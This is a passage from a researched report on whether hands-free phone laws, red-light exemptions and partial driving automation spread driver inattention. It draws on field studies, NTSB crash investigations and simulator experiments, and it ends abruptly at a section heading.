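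### Typing and scrolling in Arizona

Typing and scrolling are better measures of spread, because a law against holding a phone forbids them and both require drivers to look away from the road. IIHS's *Arizona's 'no holding' law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025) describes the most detailed test. Arizona banned holding a phone in April 2019. Police could give warnings immediately but not citations until January 2021.

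Researchers compared trends in Arizona with those in Nevada, which banned texting and handheld calls in 2012 but had no law against holding a phone. They used roadside observers and insurers' safe-driving apps, which recorded handheld calls and phone handling at speeds of 9.3 mph or more. The table shows the app results.

| Behavior in Arizona | First year of citations | By 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a handheld call on a trip | 17% lower | 21% lower |
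| Share of driving time on handheld calls | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Chance of handling the phone on a trip | Slightly higher | 3.4% higher |
| Share of driving time spent handling the phone | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

The 3.4% figure comes from the Arizona State Law Journal. The roadside observers also saw less of both behaviors, but neither decrease was statistically significant.

If Arizona drivers had taken the law as general approval for using a phone, they should have started typing and scrolling more than Nevada drivers did. The small increase by 2024 fits this. But hands-free calls were legal in both states throughout, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of permitting those calls. Arizona state police also issued a third fewer citations in 2024 than in 2021, which could explain the increase just as well. Some cities had their own bans before 2019, which would have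 made the state law's effect look smaller.

The ban may also have reduced typing while the permission increased it, so that the two effects cancelled out. The simpler explanation is that many drivers ignored a rule that police rarely enforced. Either way, handling increased only slightly overall. Reagan, who led the study, told KJZZ's *Arizonans are making fewer handheld calls while driving* (2026) that the result was concerning because typing and scrolling are more dangerous than a call.

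Results from other states depend heavily on the comparison group and the length of follow-up. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, a company that supplies driving data to insurers, tracked phone handling in eight states that had passed bans. According to Autobody News' *Ohio Handheld Ban Has Reduced Distracted Driving More Than 8%*, the initial reduction had shrunk to 13% after three months, and by the end of 2022 drivers in those states handled their phones 3% more than in the month before the law. This rebound could mean that the hands-free permission spread to handheld use, but a general trend could also account for all of it. In Ohio, which had not yet passed its ban, handling rose 11%, from 90 seconds per hour in 2020 to 100 seconds in 2022.

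Early results from Iowa's more recent law are better. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Distracted Driving Down in First Year of Iowa's Hands-Free Law* (2026) reports that phone handling fell by 6.9% and handheld call time by 6.2% between July 2025 and May 2026. Carscoops (2026) notes that the companies behind the figures gave no details of the sample size. The reductions in the eight earlier states faded, so one year is too short to tell whether Iowa's will last.

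### Why the crash evidence is mixed

If hands-free laws made roads much safer or more dangerous, the change might appear in crash records. McCartt and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of handheld and texting bans and found widely varying results. One of the strongest studies compared collision insurance claims in three states and the District of Columbia with claims in neighboring states. After handheld bans, claims did not change significantly in California or the District, and rose slightly in Connecticut and New York.

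After police stepped up enforcement in Hartford, Connecticut, observers saw 57% fewer drivers with a phone at their ear, but IIHS reports no matching reduction in insurance claims. Several later studies found fewer fatal crashes in states with handheld bans, though Reagan cautions that the studies had methodological limitations and that their estimates varied widely.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to talk on the phone while driving. Two studies that used drivers' billing records found about four times the usual crash risk during calls, whether handheld or hands-free. *The impact of hand held and hands free cell phone use*, a federal study that recorded people's everyday driving, found an increase in risk from handling a phone but not from talking on either kind. If the federal study is right, a law that mainly moves conversations to hands-free phones would do little to prevent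 crashes.

Crash records also miss most phone use. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* compared app data with police reports for the same crashes. Drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1%. Researchers therefore have to look for an effect in all crashes, where recessions, fuel prices and other safety laws can hide it. New York's ban began weeks after September 11, 2001, and the attacks may have changed how much people drove.

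Even a clear rise in crashes after a law would not show that a permission had spread. Insurance claims rose in three of four states after texting bans, and the analysts suggested that drivers might be holding their phones lower to hide them, which would take their eyes further from the road. They had no observations to support this. If they were right, the harm would have come from the ban itself, not from the uses that remained legal.

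### Phones at red lights

Laws that allow phone use in a stopped car provide a closer test, because the permission ends at a definite moment. Ohio State University's *New Distracted Driving Law Aims to Lower Crashes and Deaths* (2023) lists a red light among the exceptions to Ohio's ban. A driver may text while waiting at the light but must stop texting before driving on. Inattention could spread beyond this permission if the driver picks up the phone before the car has stopped, keeps using it after the light changes, or puts it down but remains distracted.

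Drivers seem to handle their phones more when stopped at a light than when moving. Bernstein and Bernstein (2015), in *Texting at the light and other forms of device distraction*, counted phone use at a busy junction in Ardmore, Pennsylvania. Of 1,000 drivers waiting at the light, 14.5% were texting or otherwise handling a device, compared with 3% of 1,000 drivers in moving cars just beyond it. Rates of talking were similar, at 6.3% and 5.5%. The two samples were separate, so we can't tell from them how many drivers kept texting when the light changed.

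In Huth, Sanchez and Brusque's *Drivers' phone use at red traffic lights* (2014), observers at three junctions in Lyon, France, recorded 124 drivers who were using a phone at a red light and 124 who were not, chosen from similar positions in the queue. They noted whether each phone user stopped using it when the light turned green and whether each driver was slow to move off.

| Phone use at the red light | Drivers | Continued after green | Slow to start |
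|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 67 | 60 (90%) | 4 (6%) |
| Texting or other handling | 57 | 18 (32%) | 20 (35%) |
| None | 124 | – | 8 (6%) |

All 44 hands-free calls continued, which French law allowed. The 18 drivers still handling their phones after the light changed would have broken Ohio's rules. Up to seven of them may have been using the phone before they reached the light, in which case the wait would not explain their behavior. At least 11 had picked it up while they waited, and some of them might not have touched it without the stop.

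The Lyon study is the most direct evidence that phone use at a red light continues into driving, but it does not show that a legal exemption causes this. French law forbids handling a phone even in a stopped car, so these drivers were following their own rule rather than a legal exemption. An exemption might encourage more people to start texting at lights, but it might also make the boundary clearer and persuade more of them to stop before they drive off.

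Some drivers start using their phones too early, before the car has stopped. Tivesten and Dozza (2015), in *Driving context influences drivers' decision to engage in visual-manual phone tasks*, examined 391 hours of video from Swedish cars and found 374 occasions when drivers dialled, read or texted. Drivers were more likely to begin while stationary, but in a few cases they began while still braking, apparently because they expected to stop. They also tended to wait until after sharp turns and lane changes, so they did adjust to the demands of the road. This resembles risk compensation, but the compensation is weaker just before the permitted period begins.

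Differences between state laws offer some further evidence. Oregon and Washington prohibit phone use in a temporarily stopped car, and rear-end crashes fell there after broad bans took effect. California's law did not mention stopped cars, and rear-end crashes did not fall significantly. But California's law also applied only to drivers who were both holding and using a phone, and Reagan (2022) notes that its fine for a first offence was $20, compared with $88 in Washington and $265 in Oregon. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

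The insurers' apps could provide a better test. Cambridge Mobile Telematics counts phone handling only while the car is moving, so an exemption for stopped cars covers none of the handling it records. In Ohio, handling while moving fell by more than 8% after the law, although texting at red lights remained legal. That drop combines the effect of the ban with any effect of the exemption. Comparing states that passed similar bans with and without the exemption would help to separate the two. Ohio officials urged drivers to leave their phones alone even at a stop, according to Cleveland Scene.

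### Distraction after the task ends

Drivers in Lyon who put their phones away when the light changed were slow to start in 10 of 46 cases. Those who kept using them were slow in 14 of 78, so putting the phone away brought no measurable improvement. Some drivers may have been looking down when the light changed. The observers also knew who had been using a phone, which could have influenced what they counted as slow. But experiments in moving cars have found that distraction continues after a task ends.

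Newspapers and road safety groups often quote a figure of 27 seconds. It comes from University of Utah research for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity set up by the American motoring organisation AAA. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), 257 people drove around a residential area at up to 25 mph and, at set points, used the car's voice system to make a call or tune the radio. A small red light near the left eye flashed every three to five seconds, and drivers pressed a switch on their thumb when they noticed it.

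The researchers sorted reaction times into three-second intervals after the end of each voice task. The curve that fitted them best was approximately

$$\text{reaction time in milliseconds} \approx 806 \times n^{-0.188}$$

where *n* is the number of the interval. It gives 806 milliseconds for the first three seconds, 655 for the third interval and 533 for the ninth, which ends at 27 seconds. That was the last interval in which drivers were still significantly slower than when they had no voice task at all.

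The 27-second figure is a real finding, but it marks the end of an effect that fades gradually. More than half of the improvement between the first and ninth intervals came by the third. The difference between the first and ninth intervals was 273 milliseconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels about 3 metres. The university described 27 seconds as the upper limit for highly distracting systems and gave up to 15 seconds for moderately distracting ones.

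In a smaller companion experiment, *The Residual Costs of Multitasking*, Turrill, Coleman and colleagues tested 65 drivers with the voice assistants on three phones. They found a shorter lingering effect, which lasted 18 seconds after tasks that took about 30 seconds. Between tasks, drivers reacted 68 milliseconds more slowly on average than in ordinary driving. The durations from the two experiments are not directly comparable, because a larger sample can detect smaller differences and so tends to find a longer effect. Turrill and colleagues also analysed only the first 24 seconds after each task, so they could not have found an effect lasting 27 seconds.

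They propose that the finished task may continue to occupy the driver's mind, or that the driver may need time to work out again what is happening on the road. Neither explanation depends on habit, trust or a belief that phones are safe, so this kind of carryover could affect a driver who knows the law and follows it exactly. A permission adds to the carryover by encouraging more of the tasks that cause it.

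The Utah drivers did their voice tasks in a moving car, so the experiments do not show how long distraction lasts after someone texts at a standstill. If it lasts about as long, a driver would need to put the phone down well before the light changes. Ohio's exemption does not require this, and drivers often cannot tell when the light is about to turn green.

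## Partial automation: inattention while the system is on

A driver on a hands-free call still steers the car. With partial automation, drivers who are allowed to relax their hands could also look away and let their minds wander, even on an approved road while the system is working as intended.

### A glance that resets the timer

The BlueCruise driver who hit a stopped Honda in San Antonio in February 2024 had driven his car for more than 11,000 miles, and police saw no sign that he had been drinking. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at his speed. The NTSB used data from the camera facing him to reconstruct his last five seconds. He looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or 1 second in total. Elsewhere, the NTSB report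 puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but that figure matches only his longest single look at the road.

Throughout those five seconds, the monitoring software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the road had restarted the five-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat the cycle indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

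A glance long enough to pass the camera's check may be too short for the driver to see a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people could usually detect it in less than half a second. When only 1% did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A stopped car on a flowing motorway is much more like the 1% case. In a simulator study that the NTSB also cites, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after looking for less than 1.1 seconds. They crashed more often after the longer looks and not at all after the shorter ones.

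The San Antonio driver did get two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He only had to look at the road to end each alert, and within three seconds of the second one he was looking at the screen again. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He had an obvious reason to say so, but he may also have believed it, since he had looked up whenever the car prompted him.

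He may not have known how much the car depended on him, either. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, because the sensors could mistake a sign or bridge for a vehicle and cause the car to brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limitation. Thousands of uneventful miles would not have revealed the danger, so risk compensation would not have prompted him to take more care.

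### Alcohol, speed and a phone in Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai on a motorway in Philadelphia. The crash killed the Hyundai's driver and a man he had stopped to help, whose car had broken down. The camera data show the 23-year-old Ford driver facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and the software classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

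NTSB investigators tested the same phone position in another Mach-E. Whenever their volunteer looked at a phone held there, the software recorded the volunteer as looking through the windscreen. The driver had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB suggests that she held the phone there to avoid another alert.

Alcohol alone could explain why the driver did not react, so this is not clearly a stronger case of spread than San Antonio, even though hands-free mode left her hands free to use a phone. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14–0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes that a driver is impaired, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Roughly 30% of US road deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes that involved alcohol, and most cars on the road in those years had no hands-free mode.

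She was also driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. At the limit, she would have had up to 7.9 seconds to see the Hyundai instead of about 5. Another car had swerved out of her lane shortly before, which may have reduced that time further. She switched BlueCruise on less than two minutes before the crash, and the car's log shows her travelling at about 77 mph before then, so the permission did not start the speeding. The log also records that her eyes were off the road at that point. This may be an error, since the camera is meant to monitor drivers while BlueCruise is running, but if it is correct, she was already inattentive before the permission applied.

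The NTSB lists impairment, disengagement and speeding as factors that may have interacted, without trying to separate them. The crash is therefore weak evidence that hands-free driving makes a sober person look away. It is better evidence that Ford had set the conditions for hands-free driving too broadly. Hands-free mode remained available in the roadworks because the lanes were still wide enough, and the car's map still showed the old limit of 55 mph. The car could also adjust its cruising speed to the posted limit, but Ford let drivers leave this feature off or set it to allow 20 mph over.

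### What the NTSB recommended

In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change driver monitoring in its new vehicles. The system should warn drivers about short glances away from the road that add up over time, detect whether they are looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight, and time its alerts to keep glances away as short as possible. The NTSB also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to limit speeding more tightly. It asked NHTSA to require better monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for manufacturers.

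Europe already has a stricter standard. To get top marks from Euro NCAP, a car-safety rating programme, a car must warn drivers who look away for 3 seconds continuously or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The running total resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least 2 seconds. By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver exceeded the 10-second limit by at least 4 seconds, and none of his last three looks at the road was long enough to reset the total.

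Still, he had already responded to two alerts and gone back to the screen, so a third might not have saved anyone. The NTSB therefore also wants systems designed to keep drivers involved. It cites research on cars that share the steering with the driver and hold the centre of the lane less precisely. Drivers notice the small deviations and stay more engaged. This works only if their hands are on the wheel, so a manufacturer that offers hands-free driving gives up one of the more promising ways to keep people attentive.

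The NTSB also wants cars to record when the automation is on and what alerts it gives, and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Gaps like these make official counts of crashes involving partial automation too incomplete to determine whether hands-free driving makes them more common.

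### What new Autopilot users learned

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) tracked how 14 drivers changed as they got used to partial automation, which none of them had used before. The researchers, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent each driver a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, switched on.

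Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The car checked for slight turning force on the wheel because it could not detect touch. If it sensed none for a while, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The 14 drivers triggered 3,858 of these alert sequences, about one every 3 miles, and 98% ended at the first, silent reminder.

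| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders only | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Alerts that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |
| Initial reminders with no hand on the wheel (calculated) | about 52 | about 189 | about 3.6 times as many |

The first two rows are the study's own estimates, which allow for differences between drivers. The third combines them with another of its findings: drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. So most early reminders went to drivers who were obeying the rule but not moving the wheel enough for the sensor, while most reminders in week 4 went to drivers who had let go. If the reminders with usable video were typical, those given to drivers with no hand on the wheel more than tripled, a much larger increase than the 26% rise in all reminders.

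Autopilot officially did not permit hands-off driving, but in practice drivers could let go of the wheel until a reminder appeared, then nudge it and let go again. Their use of this allowance deepened over the month. They drove hands-off more while the system was on, and mostly stopped short of the louder alerts. After a reminder ended, they also let go again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

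The evidence that inattention spread from drivers' hands to their eyes is weaker. Around the initial reminders, the share of time that drivers spent on other activities, such as eating or handling a phone, rose by 9 percentage points between the first week and the last. Looks at places such as the lap or the back seat also rose by 9 points, but looks at the car's central screen fell by 8, so the time spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds on either side. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of growing familiarity with Autopilot from those of growing familiarity with the car.

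The study shows more clearly how drivers can end up satisfying the sensor instead of doing what it was meant to check. They were supposed to supervise the car and be ready to take over, but the sensor checked only for a small turning force on the wheel, which a driver can apply without looking up. Drivers ended 126 alerts by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned against training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of a trip that ended in an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and sensed force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

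A camera that monitors the driver's eyes measures attention more directly than a sensor in the steering wheel, but drivers can learn its limits too. The San Antonio driver could pass the system's check with a 0.2-second look, much as Autopilot users could by nudging the wheel.

The same ability to learn can also make drivers safer. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. One driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, and even that driver began responding faster. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people adapt to whatever a safeguard enforces, so earlier alerts and faster escalation might leave them less time to do other things. They have not yet tested this.

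### A comparison with days without automation

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to measure how much automation adds to distraction, and it found that automation added surprisingly little. The team lent cars to 30 commuters in Utah for six to eight weeks and encouraged them to use the automation on interstate highways whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they were told not to use it. Coders recorded each driver's behavior from video of that day and of another day with similar weather. The part of the screen that showed the automation's status was taped over so that the coders would not know whether it was on.

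This let the team compare driving with automation on to the parts of the same day when drivers chose to steer for themselves, as many earlier studies had done. They could also compare it to driving on days when automation was forbidden.

| With automation on, drivers showed | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with no-automation days |
|---|---|---|
| Radio listening | More | More |
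| Texting | More | No clear difference |
| All side tasks combined | More | No clear difference |
| Visible signs of fatigue | More | No clear difference |

The two columns differ because drivers chose when to use automation. They used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when they were probably also less inclined to text. Comparing automated with manual stretches of the same trip therefore partly compares easy driving conditions with hard ones. The no-automation days included both, so they better show what drivers would have done without the system. IIHS and MIT's study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which found more distraction with the system on, also let drivers choose when to use it.

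The Utah study does not rule out an effect. Texting was most common with automation on, less common on the no-automation days and least common when drivers chose to drive manually. With 30 drivers, the team could have missed a moderate increase over the no-automation days. The coders recorded tasks but not where drivers were looking, so they would have missed a driver who stared at the scenery.

The comparison could also miss carryover, because the same people drove on both kinds of day. If automation had made them readier to pick up their phones, and the habit had carried over to the days without it, phone use would have risen on both and the comparison would have shown no difference. Smartphone use did rise over the weeks, with no sign that the trend depended on whether automation was on. Carryover could explain this rise, but so could growing familiarity with the car. Drivers texted unusually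 little in the first week, so they may also have been aware of the camera at first and later forgotten about it. A separate group of commuters who never had automation would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

The main findings of the Utah and Autopilot studies conflict less than they seem to. Mueller and colleagues compared later weeks with earlier ones, always with the system on, while Cooper and colleagues mainly compared driving with and without it. Where the two studies measured the same thing, their results were consistent. Warnings became more frequent in Utah as well, and some drivers there treated them as a nuisance to silence with light pressure on the wheel. Drivers could well become more casual about a system's reminders without texting much more than they would have anyway.

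Neither study tested formal permission to take hands off the wheel. All the Autopilot users and 29 of the 30 Utah drivers had cars that required hands on the wheel. The other Utah driver had a Cadillac that monitored the driver's eyes instead. The best direct tests of hands-free permission are therefore the simulator and test-track experiments. In those, the permission made little difference to where people looked or how soon they steered away from an obstacle.

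### What owners consider safe

The NTSB summarises a 2024 IIHS survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. In all three groups, owners said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving while using the system, and they believed this was safer than doing the same things while driving manually. The proportion comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

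The difference between manufacturers suggests that design and marketing affect what drivers think they may do. But drivers who want to do other things at the wheel may choose the brands that seem to allow it. Drivers' accounts of their own behavior are also less reliable than video.

The survey is somewhat reassuring about whether inattention spreads to manual driving. If owners think using a phone is safer with the automation on, they presumably still see it as more dangerous with the automation off. If risk compensation holds, they would then be more careful when they steer for themselves. The danger is that they overestimate how much safer the automation makes them, as the San Antonio driver may have done.

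Mueller and colleagues report that regular users in the same survey described attention reminders as only mildly annoying and lockouts as much worse. This fits the behavior of the Autopilot drivers, who put up with more reminders and avoided the alerts that could lead to a lockout.

IIHS has rated the safeguards of partial automation systems since 2024. Among other things, it tests whether the car notices a driver holding a phone-sized object and whether a weight attached to the steering wheel can fool the sensor. Consumer Reports began its own ratings a year earlier. The NTSB notes that the two organisations sometimes rate the same vehicle differently, and argues that manufacturers need an authoritative standard.

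### Roads the system was not designed for

Drivers can also use a system on roads it was not designed for. Manufacturers can prevent this more easily than inattention, because software can limit the permission to mapped roads. Ford does this for hands-free BlueCruise, and the NTSB praises the restriction because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six other manufacturers to add safeguards against use in unsuitable conditions.

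Ford's restriction does not cover the hands-required mode, so a driver who gets used to relaxing on the motorway could keep much of the same assistance on a road with junctions and pedestrians. Drivers can use that mode at up to 113 mph, a speed the NTSB calls clearly excessive.

The NTSB gives no figure for how often this happens. The two driving studies can't show it either, because Cooper and colleagues kept only footage from interstates, and Mueller and colleagues did not separate their results by road type. To measure this kind of spread, researchers would need to record where drivers switch the system on and how attentive they are there. Comparing cars that have a map restriction with similar cars that lack one would then show how much difference the restriction makes.

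### Texting when traffic allows

On 4 December 2025, a Tesla driver asked on X whether drivers could now text while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's more advanced partial automation system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, reports that Musk had told shareholders a month earlier that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and that Tesla expected to relax this.

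This permission lets drivers take their eyes off the road as well as their hands off the wheel, and its condition is much vaguer than Ford's. A BlueCruise driver can see which mode is running, but a Tesla driver can't see which traffic conditions make texting acceptable. InsideEVs found the meaning of Musk's phrase unclear in *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. To find out what was allowed, drivers would have to look at their phones and see whether an alert appeared. They would learn how much inattention the software allows, as the Autopilot users did, but that amount might not be safe.

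The driver's remaining duty is just as unclear. Rogelberg reports that texting while driving is illegal in every state except Montana, and partial automation does not make it legal. In the Model Y manual, Tesla tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. A driver who follows Musk's reply may violate both the law and Tesla's instructions. Mueller, the IIHS researcher, told Rogelberg that if Tesla condones texting, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore", because they assume the driver is paying attention.

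Federal investigations of Tesla have focused on related problems. In October 2025, before Musk's reply, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and swerved into other lanes. *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports that in March 2026 the agency stepped up a second investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, into whether the system detects obstacles and warns drivers in poor visibility.

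Members of Congress have asked more directly about drivers' attention. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted the system with misleading safety statistics, which could affect how drivers use it. In September, a member of the House asked the agency to act on misuse of both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, citing 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

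The videos show that monitoring can fail to keep a driver awake, but they don't show that automation makes people fall asleep more often. A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car usually leaves the road within seconds, before anyone can film them. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about such videos, and the drivers in their study looked no more tired on days with automation than on days without it. But those drivers were commuting in daylight, and nobody had told them they could stop watching the road.

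## Manual driving after using automation

Any permission to relax ends when a driver switches off partial automation, so manual driving afterward is the most direct place to look for carryover.

Most researchers have recorded drivers only while the automation is on. One field study also reports manual driving in detail, and several experiments have tested drivers in the seconds or minutes after they used automation.

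### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent each of 29 Boston-area commuters a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control (ACC), which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering. Pilot Assist required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and warned them if they let go for long. After about 90 minutes of training, the commuters could use either system or neither, as they would in their own car.

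Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the study, so the team divided the drivers into three groups. Group A (10 drivers) took part before the first update, group B (10) between the two, and group C (9) after both. The first update seemed to keep the automated steering active in more places, such as curves and motorway exits. The second made the warning to hold the wheel more urgent.

The team collected 139.9 hours of video from motorways and similar roads at speeds above 25 mph. Coders noted when drivers were doing something that needed their eyes and a hand, such as handling a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

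| Share of driving time distracted, weeks 1–2 → weeks 3–4 | Manual | ACC | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% → 16.8% | 7.6% → 9.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% → 9.6% | 14.7% → 16.3% | 7.4% → 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% → 18.7% | 18.7% → 17.9% | 31.8% → 33.7% |

With Pilot Assist on, distraction more than tripled in groups A and B. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, roughly twice as much as in manual driving. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that group C relaxed sooner because its drivers drove so much on roads that suited the system. Their training had also emphasised the automation's benefits, while training for groups A and B had emphasised its limits.

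Some of the Pilot Assist figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, Group B's ten drivers used the system for a combined 0.6 hours, so their 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. The manual figures, which are the ones that could show carryover, are more reliable because they come from at least nine hours of driving in every group and period.

### Manual distraction did not follow automation use

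If using automation made people less attentive in manual driving, the groups that used it most should have changed most. The next table makes that comparison. The hours and shares of automation use combine ACC and Pilot Assist and are calculated from the study's totals.

| Group | Change in manual distraction | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share of driving time with automation | Automation per driver |
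|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.7 points | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 17% | 35 minutes |
| B | −3.2 points | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 18% | 31 minutes |
| C | +3.5 points | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) | 56% | 4.6 hours |

The odds ratios come from a model that accounts for repeated observations of the same drivers, so they don't match the raw percentages exactly. The increases in groups A and C are statistically significant, while the decrease in group B could be due to chance.

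Groups A and B used automation about equally, yet distraction during manual driving rose in group A and fell in group B. Group C used automation about eight times as much per driver as group A, but its increase in distraction was similar. It also seems unlikely that 35 minutes of automation over four weeks changed how group A's drivers behaved at the wheel, though they may also have used the systems on roads that the coded video does not cover.

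Groups A and B, both light users, could serve as a rough comparison group. Taken together, their manual distraction rose by 1.5 points, against 3.5 points in group C, a difference in differences of 2 points. But A and B differ from each other by 7.9 points even though they used automation equally, so that 2-point difference is well within the variation between similar groups.

The individual behaviors also differed between groups. In group A, phone handling during manual driving rose from 0.3% to 1.7% of the time, while in group B it stayed below 0.5%. In group C, most of the increase came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, which drivers did before cars had any automation.

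One result resembles a habit that began with Pilot Assist. Group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time using Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. In manual driving, the figure rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. These manual episodes averaged about two seconds and totaled roughly five minutes among ten people in the last two weeks, so one or two drivers could account for the increase. In group C, a single driver produced 87% of the hands-off time with ACC in that period.

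### What else could explain the increase

All 29 drivers had access to the automation, and no comparison group drove the same Volvo with it disabled, so we can't tell how much manual distraction would have risen anyway. As in the Utah study, drivers may have grown used to the car and forgotten about the cameras.

The drivers also chose when to use the automation, and they used it less over time. In group C, the automation's share of driving time fell from 62% in the first two weeks to 48% in the last two. If these drivers began to steer for themselves on quiet stretches where they had previously used Pilot Assist, more of their manual driving would have been in easy conditions. Distraction in manual driving could then have risen even if no driver had become less careful.

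Group C's totals fit this explanation. Across all three modes, its drivers were distracted for 23.1% of their driving time in the first two weeks and 22.1% in the last two. They did no more side tasks overall, but they did more while driving manually. In group A, total distraction rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and a change in when people used the automation cannot explain that increase.

Carryover remains possible. Group C's drivers may have become used to doing side tasks with Pilot Assist and kept doing them after switching it off, which would produce the same totals. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to control when each driver used the automation, as the Utah team did on its no-automation days.

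### Following distance after an automated convoy

Simulators make drivers easier to compare because every driver meets the same road and traffic. In *Carryover Effects of Highly Automated Convoy Driving on Subsequent Manual Driving Performance*, Skottke, Debus and colleagues (2014) had 19 people follow a car manually for 12 km, then with automation for 33 km, and then manually for another 12 km. The car in front drove at a steady 100 km/h. The automation kept a gap of only 0.3 seconds, or about 8 metres, as in a convoy designed to save fuel. A comparison group of 22 people drove manually throughout.

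| Manual driving | Before automation | After automation | Effect size (standard deviations) | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the car in front | 2.7 s | 2.1 s | 0.87 | No reduction |
| Smallest gap | 1.5 s | 1.1 s | 0.76 | No reduction |
| Variation in lane position | 0.18 m | 0.22 m | 0.9 | Similar increase |

At 100 km/h, the average gap shrank by about 17 metres. Some drivers followed only 0.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The gap returned to its earlier level about 10 km, or roughly six minutes of driving, after the automation ended.

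Drivers wandered more within their lane after using the automation, but those in the comparison group, who had driven manually throughout, also wandered more as the drive went on. The more likely cause is the long, monotonous drive, which both groups rated as boring. Without the comparison group, the increase would have looked like carryover from the automation.

The comparison has weaknesses. The team did not assign people to the groups at random. It tested the manual group later, at a different university, and that group was younger, with an average age of 24 compared with 29. The test for the difference between the groups also has 21 degrees of freedom, where a standard comparison of 41 people would have 39, so the reported significance is less secure than it appears. Still, the gap shrank sharply after the automation and then recovered, which general tiredness would not explain.

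### Copying the automation's gap

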